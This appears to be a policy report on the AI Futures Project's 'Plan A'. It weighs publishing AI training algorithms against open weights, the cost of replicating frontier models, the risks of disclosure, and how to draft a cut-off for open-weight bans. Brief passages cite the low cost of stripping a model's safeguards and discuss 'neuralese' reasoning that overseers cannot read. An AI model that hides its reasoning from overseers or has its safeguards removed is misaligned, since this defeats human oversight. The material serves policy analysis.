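The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The low figure leaves out better data, while the highest includes everything that lets a latecomer match an older model's ability, including later training. Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks, which would make the savings look larger than they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that its earlier work assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the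 estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training computing as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this and similar models that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell two- to fivefold a year. CNAS, an American think tank, had forecast that the cost of a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. A sixfold saving is therefore plausible but higher than either estimate, and a cautious budget would assume less.

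A laboratory under Plan A might also not get the saving, for two reasons. First, publication would give companies less reason to invent new methods, and if invention slowed, prices would fall more slowly too. Second, the frontier moves. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A laboratory that waits two years can cheaply copy what is by then an old model, but the newest model may cost more than ever to build.

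### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. The design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A university that tried the published design on a small model would conclude that it hardly mattered.

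The claim that most progress in algorithms is of this kind comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, the team removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the changes had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so while multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7 over an older design, all the changes together gave only 7.9.

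The team then compared designs at different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, processes many words at once. Its advantage grew with the amount of computing, while later refinements gave about the same gain at every size. The gain from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data, also depended on scale.

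Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold algorithmic gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The claim that most algorithmic progress depends on scale is based on these two factors. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller ones.

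The experiments used tiny models, of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends the results by about five orders of magnitude. The team also did not run its own experiments on better data or later training. But both big improvements were published openly, the transformer in 2017 and Chinchilla scaling in 2022, and only organisations with a great deal of computing could get most of the benefit. This is a poor precedent for the hope that publishing algorithms would let small laboratories keep up.

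A well-funded laboratory has reason to want scale-dependent methods disclosed. Finding such a method takes expensive experiments at large scale, and a laboratory about to spend $139 million on a run would get the full advantage of a method someone else had found. Scale-dependent methods are more of a problem for groups waiting for prices to fall. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. But if the new methods work best in runs much larger than that, the smaller run would lose some of the saving, and the price would fall more slowly than in the table. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods work equally well at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

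### Data, environments and hardware

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues this mostly from experience and admits that without detailed evidence the argument is "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI still finds it persuasive. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not different enough to explain such a gain. Meanwhile, developers have gone from using raw web pages to using text that they filter, rewrite and often generate for the tasks they care about.

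A one-paragraph description of a web-page filter is enough for others to apply it to the same public pages, but a description can't replace licensed books or millions of worked solutions from paid experts. If Millidge is right, followers would get only the less valuable half of the recipe because Plan A keeps data secret, and they would have to rebuild the rest.

Reinforcement-learning environments matter for the same reason. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text before the later stages of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the same index, at 137 against 149. A follower who copied only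 the pretraining method would have missed these gains. Whether a follower could get them under Plan A would depend partly on whether environments counted as public code.

Developers also tune their training code to particular chips, and the benefit may not carry over to others. Many now do part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster but less exact. Nesov writes that this makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast and older Nvidia chips about twice as fast. A laboratory with older or Chinese chips could follow the published code and still pay more for the same model. It would also need engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips running together, a skill people learn mainly by doing it.

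Plan A would deal with part of this problem better than ordinary publication does. Outsiders could buy experiments in the research data centres to find out why a method failed for them, instead of guessing as they have to today.

### Models that others have rebuilt

The clearest case of rebuilding a model from a published method is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. When it won a public competition in late 2020, outsiders knew only its broad outline. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team working from that outline came close to matching it within seven months. In July 2021 DeepMind published the full method, the weights and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. A university-led group then wrote the missing code, rebuilt the training data, trained the model from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy (Ahdritz et al.,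 2022, *OpenFold*). A frontier language model would be harder to rebuild because it has far more parameters than AlphaFold 2, which has fewer than 100 million. Its main training data also isn't public, whereas the protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2 already were.

Companies have also copied each other's language models without a published method, so knowing that something is possible may be enough. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its method secret. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, with comparable scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap.

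DeepSeek then published R1's weights and described its training method, but kept the training code and data private. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the reinforcement-learning stage on an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after training the same model this way. The team's first attempt, using the algorithm DeepSeek had described, scored 30. They found that the model was becoming too repetitive and that it learned nothing from many practice problems because it always passed or always failed them. After four changes to the method, they reached 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek, about two months after R1 came out.

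It took skilled researchers at ByteDance, one of China's richest technology companies, to match only one stage of training, on one subject, in a model about a twentieth the size of R1. The published description was correct but left out details worth 17 points. Under an open-algorithm rule the code would be public, so the team would presumably have found those details in days, but they would still have needed the practice problems.

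Anyone with enough chips could repeat the training of Ai2's Olmo 3, because Ai2 published everything, including the data. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. But its largest version has only 32 billion parameters, and some of the efficiency came from distillation, so Ai2 relied partly on stronger models that others had paid to train.

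None of these cases involves a frontier language model rebuilt from published methods, because no company has published the full methods for one. The closest evidence is how long rivals take to catch up without them. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Publishing the methods would reduce the time rivals spend working out what the leader did, but it would not shorten the training run, which might take three months, or supply the chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because the leaders also copy the followers' ideas.

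### Altering a finished model

Modifying an existing model costs thousands of times less than training a similar one. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or $1.2 million at the prices in this section. Removing its safeguards cost less than $200, about 6,000 times less. For a model as large as Kimi K3, restoring filtered knowledge would cost roughly $20,000, about 7,000 times less than a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

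Adding abilities is cheap too. DeepSeek used text that R1 had written to train several of Alibaba's open models, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough for this. One pass through that much text with a model of 32 billion parameters takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

which costs about $1,100, not counting the cost of producing the text. The result scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1 itself. Smaller models learned less. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The copies also tend to be weaker outside the tasks they practised, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

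The main practical difference between publishing weights and publishing methods is how much it costs to use them. A student with a credit card can alter an open-weight model, but only a company or a government can afford to use a published method at full scale. This difference supports the AI Futures Project's claim that open weights are easier to abuse than open algorithms. It also means that publishing methods can't replace open weights for the startups, hospitals and researchers who adapt models now, since very few of them could afford to train one.

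### Who could do it at each budget

The necessary chips exist, and most of them are outside the control of the best-known AI startups. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of it belonged to or served others. The table below shows what various organisations could buy at two dollars per chip-hour if they spent the whole of an illustrative budget on the final training run. The last two columns show how long they would have to wait until they could afford to train a model as good as today's 10^26 FLOP model. One column assumes Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly saving, and the other assumes a 2.2-fold saving, which Epoch AI derived from the results of Gundlach and colleagues.

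| Organisation | Final-run budget | FLOP it buys | Wait at 6 × a year | Wait at 2.2 × a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival company or wealthy state | $1 billion | 7 × 10^26 | None | None |
| Smaller rival company | $140 million | 10^26 | None | None |
| University consortium with public funding | $10 million | 7 × 10^24 | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Well-funded research group | $1 million | 7 × 10^23 | 2.8 years | 6 years |
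| Ordinary research group | $100,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 4 years | 9 years |

Rival companies would gain the most from disclosure. Meta, Amazon and the larger Chinese developers already have chips, engineers and data, so they could work out whatever the published methods left out. A smaller company such as MiniMax or Z.ai could probably manage one training run of 10^26 FLOP, but at 2025 levels of spending it would risk most of a year's budget. Neither could afford to train GPT-6 Astra, whose final run alone cost an estimated $1.3 billion.

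Many governments could afford $140 million, or even a billion, but are more likely to have trouble getting people and chips. A government that had never trained a large model would have to hire a team away from companies that pay very well, and American export controls limit which chips some countries can buy. A government could also pay a company to build the model, as governments do with satellites and fighter jets.

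Apertus, the Swiss national model, shows roughly how much a university consortium can do. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a sixteenth of the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models and would cost about $9 million at these prices. With published methods, a similar consortium could perhaps match a 2026 frontier model in 2028 or 2029, provided it could get comparable data, but frontier models would have advanced by then.

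A single research group could not rebuild a frontier model within a useful time. It would instead use published methods to study training on small models, or pay to run experiments on someone else's models. The long time estimates in the last two rows are the least reliable, because they assume that methods from huge training runs work as well in runs hundreds of times smaller.

Disclosure therefore keeps replication feasible for perhaps the twenty or thirty richest organisations in the field, but for almost no one else. Even those organisations would lose much of the benefit under Plan A. A consortium that raised $140 million to train its own model would have to do so in a monitored research data centre, and it could neither examine the model's internals nor take a copy away. A laboratory that rebuilt the model could examine and keep it only under a simpler disclosure law, without the plan's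 security rules.

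## Whether publishing algorithms is itself dangerous

Publishing the training methods of 2026 would probably add little danger, because hardly anyone has enough chips to build a frontier model with them. That would change if somebody discovered a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on ordinary computers. Publishing such a method would be more dangerous than publishing any set of weights, and nobody could undo it. Some critics of Plan A therefore want governments to keep methods secret. Séb Krier objects to forced publication because companies would have less reason to invent methods they had to give away.

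### Superhuman AI on a gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models are the wrong kind of AI and that someone will eventually find a much better kind, which learns more like a brain. He treats the human brain as proof that a better learning method exists. He thinks the method has to be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in our genome.

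Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new kind of AI would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

This would cost about $28,000 on H100 chips rented at two dollars an hour and running at 40% of full speed. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to arrive within about two years of the first results that impress anyone.

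A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement drew on Byrnes to argue that Plan A guards against the wrong thing. The plan controls what people do in giant data centres but makes the ideas public, so researchers could keep sharing discoveries until one of them published the efficient method. Even the much stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A method slightly more than twice as efficient as Byrnes expects would fall below that limit.

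Someone who replied to Byrnes expected more warning. Early versions of a new method would be inefficient, so they would need a very large cluster of chips to do anything useful. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would probably have used a much bigger cluster to train an AI that could automate large parts of AI research. Under Plan A, that cluster would be in a monitored data centre, where regulators would see what was happening.

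Publication would also reveal the discovery to everyone else. The AI Futures Project's own scenario includes such a discovery in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, meaning AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. Companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice and start arguing about what to do. Regulators could still ban the method from monitored data centres, but a covert project would already have the results and could build on them.

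Nobody knows how likely Byrnes's scenario is. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past gains from better algorithms came from methods that help mainly in large training runs. Their estimate is reassuring about further improvements to language models, but it is weak evidence about a completely different kind of AI.

### Published methods and exempt models

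*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing methods with stealing weights. A thief who steals the weights can use the model immediately. Stolen methods can be used in every model the thief trains later, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train one. A thief who lacks these can sell the methods to someone who has them.

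Methods for improving a finished model are an exception. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools is cheap enough that a small team, or even one person, could use a stolen technique on a model that is already public. This is a problem for any government that publishes algorithms but bans only open-weight models released after a set date, because people could use each newly published technique to improve the exempt older models. DeepSeek showed how much further training can do when it turned its V3 base model into R1, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks.

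A government could publish only the techniques for the first stage of training, which are of little use without thousands of chips, and withhold those for later stages. But developers shape much of a model's character in the later stages, so the public would lose some of the information it needs to check for hidden loyalties.

### Secrecy and its costs

The commenter who cited Byrnes wanted governments to stop researchers from spreading advanced methods. The commenter's precedent was military radar, which the US government has restricted experts from publishing or teaching about freely since the Second World War. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the proposal, China and the United States would each have officials constantly present in the other's laboratories. The commenter accepted that this would drastically slow AI research and saw the delay as most of the benefit.

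Byrnes himself thinks regulating people who publish small experiments is hopeless. He calls it "a hell of an ask" and finds it hard to imagine governments treating such papers like nuclear secrets. He also points out that when the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

Methods would be hard to keep secret even inside the companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain a method. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to leak. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough to leak in a casual conversation. To keep methods from the most capable governments, a company might need isolated buildings, government vetting of its staff, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Weights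 need fewer of these measures because they sit in one place and are too big to memorise.

Secrecy would also leave a dangerous discovery with two governments that might use it. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about an efficient method. Another participant in the discussion asked what would then stop either government from running it in secret. The commenter had no real answer, and thought there would still be a 95% chance of human extinction within three years. Keeping the method from everyone else would only give people more time to find a way to avoid extinction.

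Publication and secrecy both look bad in Byrnes's scenario. If people learned how the new AI works, he expects the final stage of development to go even faster. If the developers kept it secret, outsiders could not assess the risks and few researchers could work on making it safe. The AI Futures Project worries more about ignorance and expects limits on speech to make the public worse at judging risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports this concern, noting that people outside the leading companies poorly understand how much progress comes from better data, from better algorithms, from more reinforcement learning and from bigger models.

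This is a good reason to publish the methods companies already use, but a weaker reason to publish every new method immediately, because the public would lose little by waiting a few months while regulators decided whether a discovery was dangerous.

### How much would leak anyway

The AI Futures Project has guessed what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement that allows new training: about 67% under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. These figures depend on how much future progress comes from ideas that are easy to pass on, such as a new architecture, and how much from large improvements to datasets. Since Plan A keeps much of the data secret, some progress would not leak even under total transparency.

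These numbers are weak evidence. The project calls them very rough, admits that its members aren't security experts, and would like experts to make their own forecasts. It also doesn't say what period the numbers cover. A leak of 47% could mean that a covert project learns about half of the new methods within weeks or over ten years.

The consequences also depend on how fast methods improve. If methods become g times as efficient each year and a share s of that progress leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale, then after five years leaks would have made a covert project g^(5s) times as efficient. The table below compares the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate with a hypothetical 1.5-fold improvement if regulators slowed research.

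| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain at 6 × a year | Gain at 1.5 × a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 404 × | 3.9 × |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 67 × | 2.6 × |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 3.5 × | 1.3 × |

If methods keep improving sixfold a year, a covert project would be six times as efficient under total transparency as under filtered transparency. If improvement slows to 1.5-fold a year, it would be only 1.5 times as efficient. The AI Futures Project's preference for openness therefore makes much more sense if Plan A can slow invention.

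### Fewer new methods, many more chips

Plan A would try to get most improvements from larger training runs. Regulators would also steer companies toward methods that don't spread easily, such as huge libraries of practice tasks, software tuned to particular chips, and techniques that work only at large scale. The reason, according to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, is that once someone discovers an algorithm, "there's no wiping it from everyone's memories".

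Relying on chips also creates the danger that, if the deal collapsed, countries would race to use AI to build better AI much faster than they could have without the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that each tenfold increase would make such a race about five times faster. A race that would have taken a year without the deal would be 5^2 = 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and 5^4 = 625 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day.

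The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return to roughly the situation before the deal. This could reduce the supply of chips to its earlier level, but the published methods would remain known. If a deal from 2029 collapsed in 2035, countries would start racing with something like the computers of 2029 and the published methods of 2035.

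Forethought adds that companies could research algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use, and would have to publish what they found. A country that broke the agreement could then choose from these ready-made methods. Regulators could limit the number of these methods by banning risky research before it produced results, which Plan A allows for the most dangerous lines of work. But they might not recognise the danger of a new kind of AI early enough to do so.

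### Would companies stop inventing?

Krier argues that compulsory disclosure would weaken property rights and the incentive to find the remaining improvements. He also doubts that capping the leaders is a good way to spread the technology, and compares the idea to calling rent control a way to increase the housing supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that disclosure would remove the commercial reason to develop new algorithms and calls this "a feature, not a bug".

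The AI Futures Project's best example is neuralese, AI reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers think AI systems would be safer if they kept reasoning in words, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival gets there first. If companies could see each other's research, each would know whether anyone was trying, and none would gain by going first because its rivals would get the results immediately. If only government auditors could see the research, companies would again have a reason to explore neuralese, and any company that had made progress would have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

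Krier and the AI Futures Project both assume that forced publication would greatly reduce invention, but the history of machine learning only partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on the transformer, which Google had published. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI on human feedback in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, when companies were publishing some of their best ideas. The commenter who wanted secrecy drew the obvious conclusion that sharing ideas speeds up research, because each laboratory can build on the others' work.

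But those companies chose what to publish, and Google could afford to give away the transformer because it made its money from advertising. A company that makes its money by selling access to the best model has more to lose from publishing its methods. Even developers that give away weights often hold back other information. Stanford (2025) describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" about their practices, which suggests they see some value in secrecy, though they may also want to avoid awkward questions about their data.

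Patents also require publication, but they give the inventor the exclusive right to use the invention for about twenty years. Plan A's disclosure rule has no such reward. A government could add one by letting everyone read a method but allowing only the inventor and paying licensees to use it. This would answer much of Krier's objection, but it would also restore the incentive that the AI Futures Project wants to remove.

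Disclosure would probably discourage expensive research the most. A company that spends billions of dollars on experiments needs to earn the money back, and it couldn't if its rivals got the results for free. Academics who run small experiments already publish their results, mostly to advance their careers, so a disclosure rule would hardly affect them. Yet Byrnes worries about these researchers, because he expects small experiments to lead to a cheap and dangerous method. Forced publication would therefore mainly slow research in large data centres, which regulators could limit directly.

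Companies would also shift their efforts to whatever they could still keep secret. Under Plan A that would include much of the training data, so competition might move to data, the part of training that outsiders are least able to check.

Krier's point about property would still matter if invention continued at full speed. Companies developed their current methods believing they could keep them, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its plan would cut their profits dramatically in the short run. Whatever a constitution requires, a government could compensate companies for the methods they already have and pay nothing for later ones.

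### Trading algorithms for chips

Publishing American methods would also give them to China. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power. He called giving up the algorithmic lead "a serious concession to China" and one reason China might accept the deal. In return, the deal would lock in some of the American advantage in chips. He has no strong opinion about the exact terms and says Americans who find them too generous could ask for more.

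America has a large advantage over China in chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. According to Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House's China committee, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years.

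The lead in algorithms seems to be smaller. Even if better methods explained the whole seven-month gap that Epoch AI finds between the best American and Chinese models, and methods improved sixfold a year, the American lead would be worth only

6^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.8

times as much computing. On these figures the United States would be giving up an advantage of about three times and keeping one of about ten.

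China may also already have many of the methods. The Astral Codex Ten essay says that most advances spread quickly from one country to the other. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by extracting American companies' innovations through distillation. If methods spread this easily, publishing them would harm the United States less than it seems. It would also benefit China less, so China might ask for something else.

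American politicians may see publishing algorithms as a large concession. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up are the terms most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Cotra, who favors full disclosure, writes in *total research transparency would be nice* that the United States would lose "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". She expects the American advantage in chips to shrink as well, because Plan A heavily regulates competition in computing power. The promised compensation would therefore depend on negotiators writing a specific ratio of American to Chinese computing power into the deal.

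The trade would also be lopsided if the deal failed. Any limit on China's computing power would end, but China would keep every method that American companies had published. The United States would keep the Chinese methods too, but as the leader it would probably have given away more than it got. The two countries could reduce this risk by publishing their older methods first and the newer ones only after the monitoring equipment had worked for a year or two. The public would wait longer for the latest methods, but neither government would have to give up its most valuable ones before it knew whether the other was complying.

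## Drafting and enforcing a cut-off date

A law that ends new open-weight frontier models has to define "open-weight", "new" and "frontier". "Open-weight" is hard to define because a developer can train a model for months and decide on the last day whether to publish the weights. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asked what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

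### What the law would forbid

Lawmakers could forbid training a frontier model with the intention of publishing it. This would work against a company like Moonshot, which promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it uploaded them. But the law would mostly discourage developers from announcing their plans, because a company that kept quiet would be much harder to catch. A company that decided to publish only after training would not have broken this rule.

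Lawmakers could instead require a licence for every large training run, on condition that the weights stay secret. The regulator would then know about each model before it existed. But the rule would also cover closed developers, who never meant to publish their weights, and somebody would have to inspect them all. The European Union's AI Act has a milder rule, under which a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, but doesn't need permission to continue.

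The simplest approach is to regulate the release of a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. It defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so uploading weights counts as deployment, just as selling access does. A release ban could use that definition almost word for word.

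A ban that applies at release is easy to understand and check, since uploads are public, but it comes very late, when a company may be one click away from breaking it. No penalty can reverse the breach, so daily fines make little sense. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per day. Such fines pressure a company to end an ongoing violation, but a company can't undo the publication of weights. A release ban would need a large one-off penalty, and probably a duty to secure the weights and to tell the regulator some weeks before any planned upload.

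### Three possible dates

Suppose a ban had taken effect on 1 November 2026, after Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale but before its weights came out. Whether the weights could still be released would have depended on whether the cut-off date applied to a model's first sale or to the release of its weights.

| The date applies to | Kimi K3.1 Pro | How a developer could exploit it | What proves compliance |
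|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Exempt | Start a run early and keep extending it | The developer's own logs |
| End of training | Exempt, even if the weights came out in 2030 | Keep finished models in reserve | Logs, or a fingerprint filed with the regulator |
| Publication | Banned | Publish in a hurry before the date | The public record |

A date tied to the start of training is the fairest to developers, because nobody would spend $139 million on a run and then learn that releasing its weights as planned had become illegal. It is also the easiest to abuse. Training has no clear beginning, since a developer can continue training last year's model, and a company could start ten runs the week before the deadline and choose among them later.

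If the date refers to the end of training, a developer could finish a model before it and publish the model years later. The regulator would need proof that the model was finished on time. A developer could provide this with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Each developer would file the hashes of its finished models by the deadline, and could later release only files that matched. This would prove when a model was finished, but the public would still get new open models until developers had released all the ones they had registered.

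The publication date is the most practical basis for the cut-off, because anyone can see when a model's weights appeared. But Congress usually debates a bill for months, and a developer with an unfinished model would have a strong incentive to skip the last safety tests and upload it before the ban took effect. Lawmakers sometimes deal with this problem in tax bills by applying the new rule from the day they announce it. That would prevent most of the rush, but it would surprise companies that had planned in good faith. They could still sell access to the models they had trained, so they wouldn't lose the whole investment.

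The EU AI Act bases its transition on the date a model was put on the European market, which is close to its publication date. Developers of general-purpose models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while the duties applied to later models at once. Giving older models a later deadline works for duties such as writing documentation, but it can't work for keeping weights secret if they have already been published.

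### An exempt model, retrained

Suppose an American company publishes an open-weight model in October 2026 that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a ban on new frontier releases takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2028 another company downloads the exempt model and spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which costs about $42 million at two dollars per chip-hour. It wants to publish the resulting model, which is much better than the original at long hacking tasks.

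Drafters need a test for when a modified model counts as new. If the law exempts everything made from a model released before the cut-off date, open-weight models will keep getting more capable. If it exempts only the original file, a hospital will not be allowed to share a version adapted to medical notes. Even sharing a compressed copy would be illegal, because compression changes the file. Existing laws and proposals offer several tests.

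| Test, if a ban borrowed it | How it applies | Can the company publish? |
|---|---|---|
| All descendants exempt | The base model predates the ban | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: total above 10^26 FLOP | 6 + 3 = 9 × 10^25 in total | Yes |
| EU guidelines: more than a third of the original computing | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | No |
| California's S.B. 1047: at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, costing over $10 million | Exactly 3 × 10^25, at $42 million | No |
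| The MIRI-linked draft treaty: more than 10^23 FLOP of later training | 300 times the limit | No, and the training itself is illegal |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, counts the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This closes a loophole, because if each modification counted only against the model before it, a group of developers could add 30% three times in a row and more than double the total while keeping every step under the EU's one-third line. Under the FRONTIER Act, a second company that added another 2 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the result would count as a frontier model. That company would have done less than a fifth of the training, so the law might treat a fairly small firm as a frontier developer. The Great American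 AI Act draft avoids this by also setting a minimum revenue, but then a small firm or a group of volunteers could make the forbidden model.

A more basic weakness of every test based on computing is that a little training can change a model a lot. On rough estimates, DeepSeek's R1 took only about a fifth more computing than its base model, V3, so the two would have counted as the same model under the one-third test. Merging two models takes hardly any computing, and connecting a model to better tools takes none. Stripping a model's safeguards takes far less computing than any limit in the table.

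A regulator could also test capability and end a descendant's exemption once it clearly outperforms the best exempt model on dangerous tasks. That fits the purpose of the ban better than counting operations. But someone would have to run the tests, and supporters of a fixed date often want one because they distrust tests. Lawmakers may also not want any rule on descendants. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier AI laws and notes that S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and modified versions of them. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

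### How a threshold ages

Most proposals define the frontier by training compute because a regulator can measure it before anyone runs the model. But training methods improve, so under a fixed threshold such as 10^25 operations, the weakest model covered and the strongest model exempted both become more capable every year.

The table shows what happens if methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, or 2.2 times, a low estimate Epoch AI derived from other research. For each year, the second and third columns give the computing that would have been needed, in the year the law passed, to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that year.

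| Years after the law | Equivalent at 6 × a year | Equivalent at 2.2 × a year | Threshold that would hold capability constant, at 6 × | Cost of a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $390,000 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $64,000 |

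At the faster rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of the law's first year while staying below 10^25 after

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. At the slower rate it would take nearly three years. In either case the ban would eventually stop doing what its drafters intended, unless they lowered the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to keep it at a fixed level of danger would move it away from the frontier. After three years at the faster rate, it would have to cover training runs that cost $64,000. Instead of a few dozen companies, the regulator would be dealing with university departments and hobbyists, many of whose models would be harmless.

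American bills mostly use 10^26. FPF finds the same figure in the Great American AI Act draft and in recent state laws. It is already too high to work as a ban on frontier releases, because even some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper still. A mixture-of-experts model that used 100 billion parameters at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

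6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above the EU's line and less than a fifth of the American one. A ban that borrowed the American definition might have left most of the strongest open-weight models legal.

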